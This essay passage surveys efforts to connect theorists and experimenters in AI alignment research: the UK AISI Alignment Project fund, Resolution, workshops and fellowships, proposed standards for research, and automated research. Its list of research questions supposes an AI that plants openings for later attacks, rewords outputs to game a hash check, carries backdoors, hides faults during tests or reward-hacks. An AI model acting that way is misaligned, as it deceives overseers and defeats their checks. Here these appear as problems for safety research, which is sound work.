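In July 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched a fund for alignment research to try to supply the missing outside contact. The fund's research agenda, The Alignment Project, is backed by more than £15 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the area, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight work the year before. The agenda sorts its questions by discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, and favours areas that the institute thinks the safety community underrates.

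Geoffrey Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, explained the reasoning at a conference in October 2025. He had sought people who had never worked on safety. *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference* (Irving, 2025) invited users of the proof language Lean, one of whom replied, "Curious. Why complexity theory?"

Irving answers this in *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, which Edmund Lau wrote up from the talk. People have put only a few thousand person-years into alignment, most of them into a handful of approaches, so a new angle is more likely to transform the subject than it would be in a mature field. Irving's precedents come from theoretical computer science. Public-key cryptography, for instance, grew out of a few ideas, such as that some calculations are easy to do but hard to reverse. These successes were chosen with hindsight, and most new angles on hard problems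 presumably lead nowhere. Irving accepts that all the fund's bets may fail, but thinks evidence of how hard alignment is would still help people decide what to deploy and how much time they need.

Irving also described two possible worlds. In "Adversaria", a capable AI exploits any gap between what people specified and what they meant, so safety has to hold in the worst case. In "Basinland", an AI that starts out close enough to good behaviour can be pulled the rest of the way, so several imperfect methods can add up to a good one. Theorists' guarantees suit Adversaria, and engineers' habit of combining partial fixes suits Basinland. Irving doesn't know which world is real, and he prefers methods that would be useful in both.

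The institute's staff restate safety problems in terms that specialists recognise. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists several dozen such questions, including these:

- **Independent evidence.** An AI can support a claim with many pieces of evidence that look separate but come from one source. If five independent pieces each favour the claim by 4 to 1, together they favour it by 4⁵, or 1,024, to 1. If all five repeat the same source, the odds are still 4 to 1. What kind of independence does a proof about debate require, and how could anyone test for it?
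- **Tasks with many good answers.** An AI could pick an acceptable answer that also serves a purpose of its own, such as a program that leaves an opening for a later attack. One idea is to accept only texts with a particular hash, a short code computed from the text. But if one text in 1,000 has the right code, the AI can reword its favourite answer about 1,000 times until it fits. How can people restrict the substance of an answer instead of its wording?
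- **Backdoors.** If a defender can learn a function from clean examples, she can build her own copy and compare its answers with those of a suspect system. Is there a natural class of functions that people cannot learn efficiently but can still defend against hidden triggers?

A complexity theorist can start on any of these without having trained a language model. But the formal versions leave things out. For example, a proof that some class of functions is defendable helps only if real networks belong to that class. *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment* therefore recommends stating what each formal version captures and misses, and later checking whether an insight from a simplified model holds in a real one.

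The application process also brought specialists and safety researchers together. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, more than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Under UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, each shortlisted applicant had four weeks to improve the proposal with a research sponsor. This is probably the programme's closest thing to a trading zone, because an expert in a field such as economics and a sponsor who knows the safety problem had to agree on one plan of work.

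By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The total comes to about £450,000 per project. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that OpenAI wanted to fund work that would still be useful if currently favoured methods stop improving with size, and that it has no say in which projects are funded.

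Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are combining theory and experiment in a funded project relevant to singular learning theory. Today's training methods find good solutions, but it is hard to predict which one. Silverstein and Ganguli are working on a method whose behaviour should follow a known probability distribution. They will test it at a meaningful scale and see whether they can steer training towards complex, aligned solutions and away from simple, misaligned ones. Other projects are more purely theoretical. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying what an AI should remember or deliberately forget. Benjamin Van Roy will model how training can produce a catastrophically misaligned system, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. His 2026 paper on fixed objectives covers a similar subject.

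The institute announced the first grants only in February 2026, so it is too early to judge the projects by their results. Some complexity theorists were already contributing to the institute's research on debate, where they found the faulty definition in the prover-estimator preprint. Their work is an example of exchange between the two communities, but it isn't evidence of the fund's effect.

The institute had also planned to take new applications in summer 2026. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme that year as unlikely, though the institute still expected to make other academic grants. The plan may have changed because several people who ran the fund had started something else.

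### Fast exchange inside one organisation

In June 2026 Irving and colleagues from the institute's alignment team joined Timaeus in founding Resolution, then called Sequent (Clark 2026, *Import AI 461*). Resolution wants theorists and experimenters to talk to each other constantly. If separate groups share ideas every six months and superintelligence arrives in three years, they will have had six exchanges.

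Its founders' own work illustrates what they hope to gain. Singular learning theory might show when during training an intervention would have the most effect, but not what behaviour to aim for. Debate might provide a judgement of which behaviour is good, but it is useless if ordinary training never reaches the honest strategies that the theorems describe. Learning theory might help determine whether training reaches them.

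This kind of communication is risky in Zollman's model. As a precaution, Resolution will give each of a handful of research directors control over the direction, culture and hiring of their own area, so one group can persist with an idea that the others have given up. In Zollman's terms, Resolution is using stubbornness in place of isolation. The founders also stay outside the AI companies, partly because they believe safety research there has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely empirical.

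The precaution may not be enough, because all the directors report to Irving and Resolution has only one funder so far. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* names Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, as its sole initial funder. The grant is $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Resolution hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Arb Research's staff estimates for theory in 2025 total at most 73 people, so Resolution alone could soon be as large as much of the field it recruits from. Resolution concedes that it may take experienced researchers away from other groups, and it doesn't plan to train beginners.

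### Conferences, fellowships and an incubator

Smaller programmes require very different levels of commitment. A conference takes a few days. The first ILIAD conference, held in Berkeley in 2024, was for a hundred or more people doing mathematical work on alignment, and participants proposed many of the sessions. A second followed in 2025. ILIAD mostly brings theorists together, which may help them but does little to connect them with experimenters.

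FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, runs meetings with a wider mix of people. *London Alignment Workshop 2026* reports more than 200 participants over two days in March, with sessions on interpretability, oversight, evaluation and governance. The attendance shows interest, but evidence of joint work would be a paper that two participants wrote together, or an experiment that someone changed after hearing a proof. Such evidence is hard to collect from these events because all conversations are off the record unless the people involved agree otherwise (*London Alignment Workshop*).

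PIBBSS runs a months-long fellowship that pairs researchers from fields such as neuroscience, physics and philosophy with mentors in AI safety. It also supports some people for longer as affiliates. One affiliate, the neuroscientist Adam Shai, produced a good example of joint work with the physicist Paul Riechers and others in 2024.

Shai and colleagues used computational mechanics, a theory from physics about how to predict a process with hidden states. For a process with three hidden states, an ideal predictor keeps track of the probability of each. Since the three probabilities add up to 1, they correspond to a point in a triangle. For the process they chose, the points that the predictor can reach form a fractal. They trained a small transformer to predict the next symbol from this process, and found the same fractal by applying a linear map to the network's internal activity. The process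 was artificial and the network tiny, but the theory had given them a specific structure to look for, which nobody had designed the network to contain. Shai and Riechers went on to found Simplex, a research organisation that Resolution lists among the theory groups now expanding.

Refine, which Adam Shimi ran at the company Conjecture in 2022, was the most demanding of these programmes. It gave a few newcomers three months to develop their own research agendas rather than join someone else's. Its aim was to increase the number of approaches before people converged, which is the opposite of speeding up exchange. Shimi later judged that the programme had mostly not produced the distinct new approaches he wanted. One small cohort is too little evidence to reject the idea, but three months is very little time to find a research agenda, given that Altair had not reached a testable theory after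 more than three years.

### Common standards for proofs and experiments

A common standard might let people from either community judge work they could not do themselves. In a modest version, researchers would write down their assumptions so that others can compare them. Shimi tried this with John Wentworth's selection theorems, which are meant to prove what kind of agent a given pressure, such as evolution or training, will produce. His questions included whether the idealised environment in a theorem resembles the real one, and whether a result about "most" agents covers the agents that people would build. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has suggested attaching to machine-learning papers a sheet that explains how the work would reduce catastrophic risk.

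For debate, such a list would include the theorists' assumption that arguments are stable and the experimenters' assumption that a judge who hasn't seen a text resembles a less capable judge.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a much more demanding code of eight duties, each scored 0 for absent, 1 for partial or 2 for met. He argues that mainstream AI research shows what systems can do on average, whereas safety research has to show what they will not do in the worst case, even if they hide their faults during tests. Most of the duties suit experiments best, but they have rough equivalents for theorems.

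| Duty | For an experiment | Nearest equivalent for a theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Register the plan in advance; release code, data and models | Publish the complete proof |
| Integrity | Report failed and null results; disclose funding | Report failed attempts and counterexamples |
| Proportionate claims | Give effect sizes and uncertainty | Claim nothing about systems that break the assumptions |
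| Verification | Commission a hostile replication of major claims | Have an outsider or a program check the proof |
| Care of materials | Keep datasets and models available and documented | Keep a machine-readable proof |
| Organised scepticism | Publish critics' attempts to break the result | Invite searches for counterexamples |
| Accounting for uncertainty | Maintain a register of what is unknown | List each assumption and how likely it is to hold |
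| Clear thinking | Label speculation as speculation | Label conjectures as conjectures |

Navaie also coded a pilot sample of ten alignment papers by himself. Nine discussed remaining risks or limits in some depth, and four reported worst-case or adversarial tests. By his criteria, only one was transparent enough, and only one reported its work completely enough. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside team's attempt to break its central claim.

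Navaie found independent verification in none of ten papers, which gives a 95% confidence interval for its true share of 0 to 3.84/(10 + 3.84), or 28%. He concludes that independent verification cannot be common in alignment research. That would follow if the sample were random and the coding reliable, but one person did all the coding, so its reliability is unknown. He is extending the study to at least 30 papers with a second coder. If none of 30 papers qualified, the upper limit would fall to 11%.

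Some of the pilot's problems would remain with a larger sample. The four papers with worst-case tests were the only four about robustness or deliberate attacks on models, where such tests are the topic, so a different mix of papers would have given a different percentage. A paper can also seldom cite a replication of its own main result, because other people replicate it after publication. The 2021 study of the CoinRun agent would fail on this point, even though two later studies repeated it. Looking for replications in the papers that cite each study would be better.

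Navaie's sample included no formal theory, and a single standard fits theorems least well on verification. A careful check can settle whether a proof is valid, whereas a replication only adds some evidence for an experimental result. But a valid proof may rest on an assumption that no real system satisfies. The 2018 theorem about debate, for example, assumed that debaters had unlimited computing power. If a checked proof received the highest score for verification, that theorem would look better supported than an experiment that three teams had repeated.

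A standard could avoid this by grading each result separately on whether it is correct on its own terms and whether it carries over to the systems people worry about. Experiments need both grades too, because an accurate measurement on a small model may not hold for a large one. Theorists and experimenters would use different methods to show that a result is correct, but they would often need each other to show that it carries over.

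Navaie reports that raters agreed well when they tried the code on eight papers (κ = 0.79, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect), so people can probably apply it consistently. No one has tested whether following it makes safety claims more reliable.

### Automated research

AI systems now do some of the research. Resolution points to coding agents, which have been able to run experiments since late 2025, and to the recent disproof of Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Experiments and proofs are easiest to automate when a computer can check whether an attempt has succeeded, which requires a score for an experiment and an exact statement to prove for a proof.

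Scores become less trustworthy as the number of attempts grows. Suppose an AI tries 1,000 changes to a training method, none of which has any effect, and measures each with a standard error of one percentage point. The best of them will appear to gain about 3.2 points. A person who tried only five would see a best gain of about 1.2 points. Testing the winning change on new data removes this error, but doesn't help if the score measures the wrong thing.

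Resolution argues that theory has the advantage here because it offers more sources of ground truth than "empirical metric climbing". In its launch post, it rated one proof as worth a thousand experiments. That is a slogan, and Resolution acknowledged in the same post that its proofs will be about toy models and will still need empirical tests. The better argument is that theory and experiment are different kinds of check, so using both catches more false progress than using either alone.

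Suppose 1% of an AI's results are real progress, and an experiment passes 90% of the real ones and 10% of the false ones. About 8% of the results that pass are then real. If a proof check has the same pass rates and its errors are independent of the experiment's, 45% of the results that pass both are real. But if the proof and the experiment share a mistaken definition, the false results that pass one will also pass the other, and the proportion stays at about 8%.

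Definitions are also the hardest part to automate. Resolution suggests that choosing good ones may be the hardest part of mathematics, and admits that current models are much worse at judging them than the best human researchers. Skalse's definition of reward hacking led to a clean theorem but counted harmless disagreements between rewards as hackable. An AI rewarded for proving theorems would have no reason to look for a better definition. Automation therefore seems likely to favour well-posed problems, in theory as much as in experiment, even though some of the vague ones may matter most.

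It could also reduce the variety of approaches. A thousand copies of one model are likely to share the same judgement about what is worth trying, so they may abandon a good idea together, much like Zollman's fully connected scientists. Having a model from a different family check the work, as Resolution plans to do, helps only if the families don't make the same mistakes.

The cost may also change who can do theory. Until recently a theorist needed little more than a salary, and one person could pursue an unpopular idea for years. If progress in mathematics comes to depend on large amounts of computing and access to the newest models, theorists working alone will find it harder to keep up. Resolution hopes to share its automation tools with smaller groups, but it is unsure how to do so while meeting the security conditions that AI companies may set for access to their best models.
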